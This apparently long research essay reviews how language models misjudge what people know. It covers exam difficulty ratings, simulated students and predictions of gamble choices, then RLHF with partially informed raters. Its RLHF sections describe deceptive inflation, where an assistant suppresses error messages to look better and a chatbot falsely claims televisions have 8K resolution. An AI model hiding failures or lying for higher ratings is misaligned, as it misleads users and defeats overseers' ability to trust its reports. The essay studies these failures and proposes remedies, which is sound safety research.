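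Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack insight into their own limits, but they asked how difficult the questions were, not whether the models would get them wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam recognised the very hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings were barely related to their success. Models therefore seem to have some sense of what they can do, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they make little use of it when they rate questions for students.

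This test doesn't rule out one version of the curse, because the prompt included the correct answer to every question a model rated, even those the model would have failed. If the model projected that knowledge onto students, it would rate nearly everything as easy, and its ratings would be only weakly related to which questions it could solve unaided. This is roughly what Li and colleagues found. Fischhoff's students and the puzzle predictors in Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment had also received the answers, but those studies included a comparison group that had not. Without such a comparison, the models' poor ratings could mean that they have little information about what students get wrong.

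### Expecting too much of students

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, provide better evidence that recent models underestimate how difficult questions are for students. They asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. On a test set of 217 questions, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, 57% of them as easy and the rest as medium. GPT-5.4 labelled 5% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1. Some of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, and the two sets of reading questions appear to overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

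GPT-5 nevertheless ranked the questions by difficulty nearly as well as GPT-4.1 did, with a rank correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.50. Its main error was to place the whole test too low on the difficulty scale. Unfamiliarity with the scale does not fully explain this, because GPT-5 still failed to identify most of the hard questions as hard after seeing one labelled example of each level.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before it answered. They scored its agreement with the true difficulty labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Confusing easy with hard lowers the score more than confusing neighbouring levels. Agreement was 0.41 with minimal reasoning, but only 0.20 with medium and 0.22 with high. Reasoning may lead the model to a solution that then makes the question look easy, as happens to people who learn the answer to an insight puzzle, but the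 study did not test this explanation.

Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student helped much more here than in the earlier study, raising its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43 in a run with 1,338 questions. Any instruction that made it rate questions as harder would produce part of that gain. But its rank correlation also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50, which suggests that GPT-5 has some information about what students find difficult that it does not fully use unless prompted. The models that predicted Mary's behaviour in the supermarket improved in a similar way when the prompt restated what she knew.

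The most accurate system was ConvBERT, a much older kind of language model that Wang and colleagues trained on questions of known difficulty. Its agreement was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1 at its best setting. Data about students therefore helped more than being able to answer the questions. This fits Tullis and Feder's view that the main problem is a lack of clues.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

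To show that knowledge itself distorts a model's judgement, an experiment has to change what the model knows and leave everything else the same. Researchers could invent facts, train one copy of a model on half of them and another copy on the other half, and ask both what percentage of students would know each fact after a short lesson. The students' success does not depend on what either copy has learned, so the two should give the same estimates. If each copy gives higher estimates than the other for the facts it has learned, both have the curse of knowledge.

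The bias weight w could be calculated from the estimates of two copies of the model. Suppose a copy that has not learned a fact estimates that 30% of students will know it, and a copy that has learned it estimates 44%. If full projection means expecting everyone to know it, w is the 14-point difference divided by the 70 points between 30% and 100%, or 0.2. Because the model would learn the facts in training, it could not just be reusing its prompt. The facts should be arbitrary, so that none is surprising enough to suggest that few people will know it.

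A simpler version would have the same model rate existing questions with and without the answers. It could also collect separate ratings for people and for language models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) did this by having Claude Opus 4.7 rate tasks for a typical model and for a typical college graduate. The most informative questions would be harder for one group than for the other. *The Shared Word* (2026) provides some from Dutch word puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements had got wrong. If it also predicted that most people would solve them, that would look much more like projection than anything in the exam studies.

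### Predicting a learner's next step

A predicted probability of success avoids the problem of an unexplained scale because it can be compared directly with how often learners succeed. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used recordings of ten students who talked through chemistry problems while working with tutoring software. For each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 read what the student had just said and estimated the probability that the next step would be correct. Its estimates averaged 69%, which was 33 percentage points too high, as the students got only about 36% of the steps right.

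Borchers and colleagues then added the problem itself, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring software's feedback. The average estimate rose to 83%, and the error grew to 47 points. One would expect this if GPT-4.1 used the extra information to solve the problem and then assumed the student could solve it too. Even with the added context, GPT-4.1 gave a successful step a higher probability than a failed one only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

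The size of the error depended a lot on the form of the answer. When GPT-4.1 only had to say whether the next step would be correct, it overestimated success by 6 points without the context and 20 points with it. Much of the original error therefore came from how the model produces probabilities. The effect of the context is more convincing, because it added about 14 points with either form of answer. WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model, showed this effect only when it gave probabilities. More context then raised its error from 45 to 55 points, but lowered it from 52 to 38 when the model answered yes or no. WizardLM-2-7B also overestimated the students more than GPT-4.1 did, which is hard to explain if the cause is knowing too much.

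Borchers and colleagues warn that a tutoring system with such inflated estimates might set work that is too advanced or withdraw help too soon. They did not test this on learners, but they found that GPT-4.1 wrote above a novice's level. When asked to continue as a student who had just said "Two atoms", the model set out a formula and worked through the whole problem. Extra context made these imitations longer and more coherent, and so less like the students' fragmentary remarks.

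### Simulated students

Developers want to try out lessons and test questions on models that play students, but the models tend to be too good. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared simulated fifth-graders with real pupils on a reading test. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models' scores were nearly perfect. The paper also measured how much the spread of scores differed from the pupils' spread, where 0 means no difference. Another group of real pupils scored 0.006, and the leading models scored between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing produced a more realistic spread than any of those models, and more capable models were less realistic than weaker ones.

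A model can fail to imitate a pupil even if its beliefs about pupils are accurate. It could predict that 69% of pupils will answer a question correctly and still give the right answer itself when told to play a pupil. *StudentSim* (2026) reports an argument by Yuan and colleagues that a model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of the student. The characters who revealed speech they could not understand had a similar problem.

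*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a simulated learner can be too competent. It may use knowledge that its assigned profile excludes, or it may notice that the misconception it is meant to have is wrong. The paper also counts cases of the opposite error, in which a model fails to show knowledge that the profile includes.

Even a model with no advantage in knowledge can be bad at predicting what a particular person knows. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a small model predicted which of 36 questions each participant had answered correctly. It did worse than a rule that always predicts the more common result, even on the 24 questions where the participants outscored the model, 65% to 60%.

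Training on data from real students seems to help more than instructions do. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites work by Scarlatos and colleagues in which such training substantially improved simulated students. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) starts from models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. These models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. The paper proposes using a second model to estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact. The simulated person would then use the fact with that probability. This would extend Zhang's filter to knowledge that a model acquired in training. But the second model would need to estimate accurately what people know, and the models in the exam studies did this poorly.

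### Assuming that people are more rational than they are

People also make mistakes when they have all the relevant information. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether models allow for this. They asked GPT-4o and other models of the time to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble pays $6 on average, so a person who cares only about expected value will take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

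When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice of the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation between its predictions and the actual choices was 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

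This error differs from the curse of knowledge because the model has no private information. The model and the person choosing are given the same odds and prizes, so giving the person more facts would not make the prediction come true. In Davidson's terms, an interpreter under the curse of knowledge attributes too many true beliefs to people, whereas the model here attributes too much coherence to them. Both errors can occur with exam questions. A medical student may never have learned what a drug does, while an SAT candidate may have everything needed to solve an equation and still make a slip. A model that underestimates the difficulty of both questions could be overestimating what students know or how well they reason.

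The correlation of 0.94 also makes the error look larger than it is. For each problem, GPT-4o predicted the choice of one person. If 60% of people took the better gamble in every problem, the best guess about any one person would always be that they took it. A model that guessed this way would have a perfect correlation with expected value without overestimating anyone. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this objection by also asking what proportion of people would choose each option. The results were similar, though the correlations with expected value were slightly lower. The tendency also depended on step-by-step reasoning, without which GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.28.

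People make a similar assumption about one another. Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, choosing one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. People's rankings closely matched those of a model in which choosers are nearly rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so their results do not show whether GPT-4o overestimates rationality more than people do.

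Later findings are less uniform. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted participants' choices between lotteries from their age, gender, education and income. Both predicted more cautious choices than people made. A model that assumed people maximise expected value would not overestimate the caution of people who are already cautious, so the 2024 finding does not hold for every kind of gamble.

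Research on newer models has mostly examined their own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than a guaranteed payment, and 3% of the time when it was lower. Neither result shows whether such a model predicts that people will choose as it does.

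## Reward learning that assumes the human saw everything

In the gamble studies, language models predicted people's choices. Reward learning algorithms instead infer what people want from their choices or ratings. This inference requires an assumption about what people knew at the time, usually that they knew all the relevant facts.

### Choices based on a false belief

Suppose Nadia likes the café across town best, then the pizzeria on her corner, then the diner next to the café. She walks past the pizzeria to the café, finds it unexpectedly closed, and eats at the diner. A learner that has the town's opening hours, and assumes that she had them too, will infer that she crossed town for the diner and wrongly conclude that she prefers it to the pizzeria. A learner that allows for her ignorance can infer that she wanted the café, and that her eating at the diner is poor evidence of how she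 ranks it against the pizzeria.

This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, under which the person's actions were close to the best available. It usually treats any departure from the best action as random noise. Averaging over many observations removes random noise but not the effect of a false belief. If a hundred people make Nadia's mistake, their choices will only strengthen the algorithm's conclusion that people like the diner.

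*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs when inferring what people like. Its program compares many possible people, who differ in what they like, which restaurants they think are open, how randomly they act and how easily they give in to temptation. It favours those more likely to take the observed route. In one example, a person takes the long way to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. If he firmly believed that the shop was open, his route makes most sense if he loves noodles. If he did not believe it, the route is no evidence of whether he likes noodles. He may also have gone the long way to avoid a doughnut shop that he finds hard to resist, so a single walk has several possible explanations.

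Evans and colleagues also asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words. One wrote that the man headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The three kinds of explanation the program favoured were also the three people gave most often. People can therefore explain a choice by a belief they know to be false, at least when the choice itself is evidence of that belief. But agreement with people is a limited test of the program, because people's inferences about preferences may be wrong, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard.

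Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who are also wrong about what their actions will do. For example, a driver who skids on ice did not want to skid, but chose actions that would have been sensible on a road with more grip. Their method starts with tasks whose goals are already known and finds the beliefs about physics that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, the standard method failed to learn the right rewards from "misguided" users, while the new method recovered them accurately.

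The known goals are essential. With only one task, the learner can explain anything a person does by supposing that he expects every action to lead to the goal. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that estimates beliefs and rewards together, which did much worse than theirs. They connect this result with a theoretical paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on how hard it is to infer someone's rationality and preferences from behaviour alone. Davidson's interpreter had a similar problem, since he had to work out Kurt's beliefs and meanings at the same time.

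Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program used the inferred beliefs to work out where players were trying to go and steered accordingly, the players landed more often and crashed less. This is evidence that the method can find real people's mistaken beliefs, but the researchers were testing assistance and did not try to learn the players' rewards.

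*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, for a class of yes-or-no decisions, a learner can identify someone's preferences more easily when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, if a doctor treats a patient she thinks has a 20% chance of being ill, and she is weighing the risks sensibly, she must consider a missed illness at least four times as bad as a needless treatment. If she had been certain of the illness, we could have learned nothing about that trade-off from her decision to treat. The inference depends on her 20% estimate, so a learner that knows the patient was ill, and assumes that she knew it too, loses this information.

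### What ordinary RLHF learns from ratings

Developers of language models often learn from people's ratings instead of their everyday choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or actions. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores how good a piece of behaviour is, and then train the AI system to behave in ways that score highly.

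Raters can be mistaken about what they are rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a simulated robot hand had to learn to grasp a ball. Raters watching videos of the hand sometimes thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

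Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its true value by the rater's own standards. The standard comparison model gives the probability that the rater prefers s to another attempt, s′, as

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

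The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better attempt. She chooses at random between equally good attempts, and if β is 1, she prefers an attempt worth one point more 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, a learner can work out the differences in value from these percentages. It cannot find the values themselves, but adding the same number to all of them would not change which behaviour is best.

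In this formula the rater judges s itself, as if she had seen all of it. Lang and colleagues replace her with a rater who sees only some observations, o, such as a video or a log file. From these she forms a belief B, which gives a probability B(s|o) to every attempt that might have produced what she saw. She then judges o by its expected value:

V(o) = the sum, over every possible s, of B(s|o) × G(s)

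The probability that she prefers o to o′ is σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). She calculates correctly from her belief, even if that belief is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

Suppose this rater supplies the comparisons and developers fit the standard formula to them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, the learner assigns each attempt the value V of its appearance, plus a constant. An AI system trained on these values will aim for behaviour that looks as good as possible to the rater. More data does not help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons.

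### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An attempt can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues call the gap an overestimation error in the first case and an underestimation error in the second, and they average each over everything a system does. They define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a system with a reference system, normally the one that is truly best for the rater.

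A system shows *deceptive inflation* if it causes more overestimation than the reference system and also looks better to the rater. An assistant that suppresses error messages would meet this definition, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

A system shows *overjustification* if it causes less underestimation than the reference system but actually performs worse. The rater is better informed, but informing them takes more away from the task than it is worth. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser learns how hard the student has worked, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

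The main theorem covers cases where the system RLHF selects is not the best by the rater's true values. That system must show at least one of the two behaviours. The proof uses the fact that how good a system looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The system RLHF selects looks better than the truly best system but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

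### An invented example

This example, with invented numbers, resembles one that Lang and colleagues analyse. An assistant installs software, and a user rates its work after reading the log. A successful installation is worth 1 to her, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. The assistant can also suppress the error message. A hidden failure is worth −1.2, because she will waste time before she discovers it. When she sees no error, she thinks the installation succeeded with probability 0.7, and that it failed and the assistant hid this with probability 0.3. The expected value to her of a log without errors is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1.2) = 0.34.

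| What happened | True value | What the user sees | Value that RLHF learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | No error | 0.34 |
| Hidden failure | −1.2 | No error | 0.34 |
| Visible failure | −1 | Error message | −1 |

The learner scores a hidden failure 1.34 points higher than a visible one, when it is really 0.2 points worse. It also scores a hidden failure the same as a success.

Suppose half of all installations fail whatever the assistant does. An honest assistant leaves error messages visible, so its true average reward is 0 and its learned average is −0.33. An assistant that hides every failure has a true average of −0.1 and a learned average of 0.34. RLHF therefore favours the assistant that hides failures. This is deceptive inflation, since average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.77. It is not overjustification, because the human underestimates both assistants' successes by the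 same amount.

The user already believes that 30% of clean logs hide a failure, but this mild suspicion does not protect her. She would rate a clean log below an error message only if she were more than 91% sure that it hid a failure. Accurate knowledge of the assistant would help more. If she knew that it hid every failure and that half its installations failed, she would value a clean log at −0.1, which is this assistant's true average value. Lang and colleagues say more generally that a rater who reasons perfectly and knows precisely how a system behaves judges it correctly on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

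Suppose now that the learner knows the user's belief B. It no longer has to treat her rating of a clean log as a verdict on what really happened. Let x be how much better a success is than a visible failure, and y how much better a hidden failure is than a visible one. Her ratings show that

0.7x + 0.3y = 1.34

The true values, x = 2 and y = −0.2, satisfy this equation. So do ordinary RLHF's answer, x = y = 1.34, and the pair x = 1 and y = 2.13, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. The learner has one equation for two unknown differences, and more ratings of the same two kinds of log won't add a second. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity". They show that it can be large enough for a learner with a perfect model of the rater to do very badly, and that in other cases it vanishes.

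### Where the error lies

The reward model in the example predicts the user's ratings perfectly. With β at 1, it correctly predicts that she will prefer a clean log that hides a failure over an error message 79% of the time. The mistake is to treat her preference as a judgment of the hidden failure, when she was judging a log that probably meant success.

The reward model predicts this user's ratings correctly but is wrong about her values. An interpreter under the curse of knowledge mispredicts her ratings instead. He knows that the installation failed and that she dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones. If he forgets that she can't see the failure, he will predict that she prefers the clean log only 45% of the time.

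Both mistakes come from assuming that the user's judgement reflects the full facts. In the standard comparison formula, this amounts to setting the bias weight w to 1. But the developers made this assumption when they chose the formula. The formula contains no estimate of the user's belief, so the learner's own belief cannot have biased one. Calling this a psychological bias would suggest remedies, such as more effort or practice, that cannot change an assumption built into the formula.

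A reward model might also have the curse of knowledge. Reward models often start as language models and could inherit a tendency to assume people know facts they cannot see. Lang and colleagues did not test for this. They fitted values to a simulated rater's choices and looked at the resulting behaviour. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared chatbots trained on different kinds of feedback. None of these three papers shows whether a trained reward model overestimates what raters know.

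A direct test would give the reward model the full record of each attempt and the part the rater saw, and ask it to predict her choice. Researchers would then change only the hidden facts. The prediction should stay the same, because the rater's view has not changed. In the software example, an unbiased prediction is 79% and a fully biased one is 45%, so a prediction of 62% would mean w is 0.5. The test would need unfamiliar tasks, because a reward model trained on many ratings of the same task would learn that hidden facts do not affect the ratings.

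### Modelling what the rater believes

If the formula is wrong about what the rater knew, developers can try to correct it. Lang and colleagues did this for four small installation problems, using a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. In two of the problems, the assistant could install a package quietly, install it with a long log that the rater disliked, or skip it. The rater saw the same empty log after a successful quiet installation as after a skipped one. Ordinary RLHF taught the assistant to skip the package when she trusted empty logs, and to write long logs when she distrusted them. The learner that accounted for her beliefs found the best behaviour in both cases, which was to install the package quietly.

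It also found the best behaviour in a third problem, where the ratings left some ambiguity, but Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. In the fourth problem, ambiguity remained and the assistant kept hiding errors. Lang and colleagues also constructed a case in which some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. Knowing what the rater believes therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless the learner also chooses cautiously among the values that fit.

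Nobody could write down a real rater's belief about everything an AI system might have done. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The value of the code is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. Her rating is the same sum calculated from the features she believes the code has.

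In Lang and Forré's example, a rater scores several blocks of code, one of which is valid but has a security flaw that she misses. If she never notices a flaw in any block, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and values that reward flaws fit the ratings just as well. Lang and Forré then add a block in which she notices a flaw. If she rates that block −3 and the block with the missed flaw 1, a flaw must be worth −4 to her, because she believes the two blocks differ only in the flaw. A learner with information about the missed flaw can then correct her rating of that block from 1 to −3.

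The rater can therefore miss some problems, as long as she recognises each kind at least some of the time and the learner can identify when she has missed one. A harmful feature that no rater ever recognises will stay ambiguous to the learner, however well it models the raters' beliefs.

To put this into practice, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal states of a capable AI model. One version of the model would process what happened, and another would stand in for the rater. Developers would fit the rater's values to the second version's features, then apply them to the first version's. The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré say its most speculative part is giving the second version the rater's blind spots. They suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using a less knowledgeable copy saved earlier in training.

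The instruction is the least promising of these. Zhang's role-playing models repeated things their characters could not have understood, even when the prompt forbade it, and telling models to answer exam questions as weak students barely changed their accuracy. Lang and Forré add that an instruction may change what a model writes without changing its internal states. An earlier copy of the model would know less, but the knowledge it lacks might not be what the human rater lacks.

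Lang and Forré suggest a better method for cases where hidden facts are the only problem. Researchers would begin with tasks where the rater lacks information but not skill, and give the second version only what she saw. The same remedy stopped the leaks in Zhang's experiments.

Suppose the learner in the software example uses a language model to estimate what the user believed, and a little of the truth leaks into the estimates. The model will estimate that she gave success a probability slightly above 0.7 when the installation succeeded, and slightly below 0.7 when the assistant hid a failure. But she saw the same clean log both times and rated it the same. If her beliefs had differed, equal ratings could only mean that she valued success and hidden failure equally. With unlimited data, the learner therefore concludes that x = y = 1.34, the same answer as ordinary RLHF, for any w above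 zero. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned values, but their proof doesn't apply here because it covers only cases without ambiguity.

Research on these problems has continued with *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which offers a theory of raters' beliefs, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), which deals with learning from preferences when part of the environment is hidden and the learner has an inexact model of how the environment changes.

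### Telling the rater what happened

Developers can also keep the formula and make its assumption more accurate by giving raters the missing facts before they rate. Liang and colleagues did this for chatbots that advise customers. In their main setting, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation is rating how well she expects her purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying.

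Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating. The customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer rates the chatbot after learning that outcome. The simulator does not need the conversation as input, so the chatbot's claims cannot sway its prediction toward a better outcome.

In training, a language model played the customer and gave the ratings. As ordinary training went on, the ratings given at the end of the conversation rose while customers' true benefit fell. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them met her requirement.

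Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. The researchers scored a purchase that lacked the required feature as −1, and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's. Satisfaction ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
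|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. The differences in the other three rows were far too large to be due to chance, though ten shopping scenarios are a narrow basis for conclusions about other kinds of advice. The hindsight training also carried over to some tests unrelated to shopping. A model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

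This is stronger evidence than belief modelling has so far, because real people used the resulting systems. But people only tested the chatbots, and the ratings used to train them came from a language model. The task also suited the method, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a definite fact that was already in the product list. A simulation is unlikely to reveal a security flaw that nobody knows about. Keeping the simulator away from the conversation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, but it does not make the simulator accurate. If the simulator wrongly reports that a product lacks a feature, honest advice will get a bad rating.

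Telling raters the outcome can also introduce hindsight bias. In the shopping task, the chatbot had all the information that determined whether a purchase was suitable, so raters could fairly blame it for a bad one. A system that gives medical advice has to do so before anyone knows how an operation will go. Raters who learn that the patient died may judge good advice harshly, as Baron and Hershey's participants did, and a system trained on their ratings might learn the defensive habits that Madarász expects of radiologists. Developers would have to show raters the information the system had at the time as well as the outcome.

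Informing raters takes time and money, but it may not be necessary for every rating. Lang and colleagues mention work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on combining a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones. In the software example, developers could investigate a sample of clean logs and tell the user which ones hid a failure. She would then prefer a known hidden failure to a visible one only 45% of the time, which shows that y is −0.2. Putting this into the earlier equation gives x = 2, so the learner has both differences. Its result would still depend on an estimate of her belief when she sees an ordinary clean log, but less heavily than before. If that estimate were 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, x would be about 1.7, and the learner would still rank success first, visible failure second and hidden failure last.
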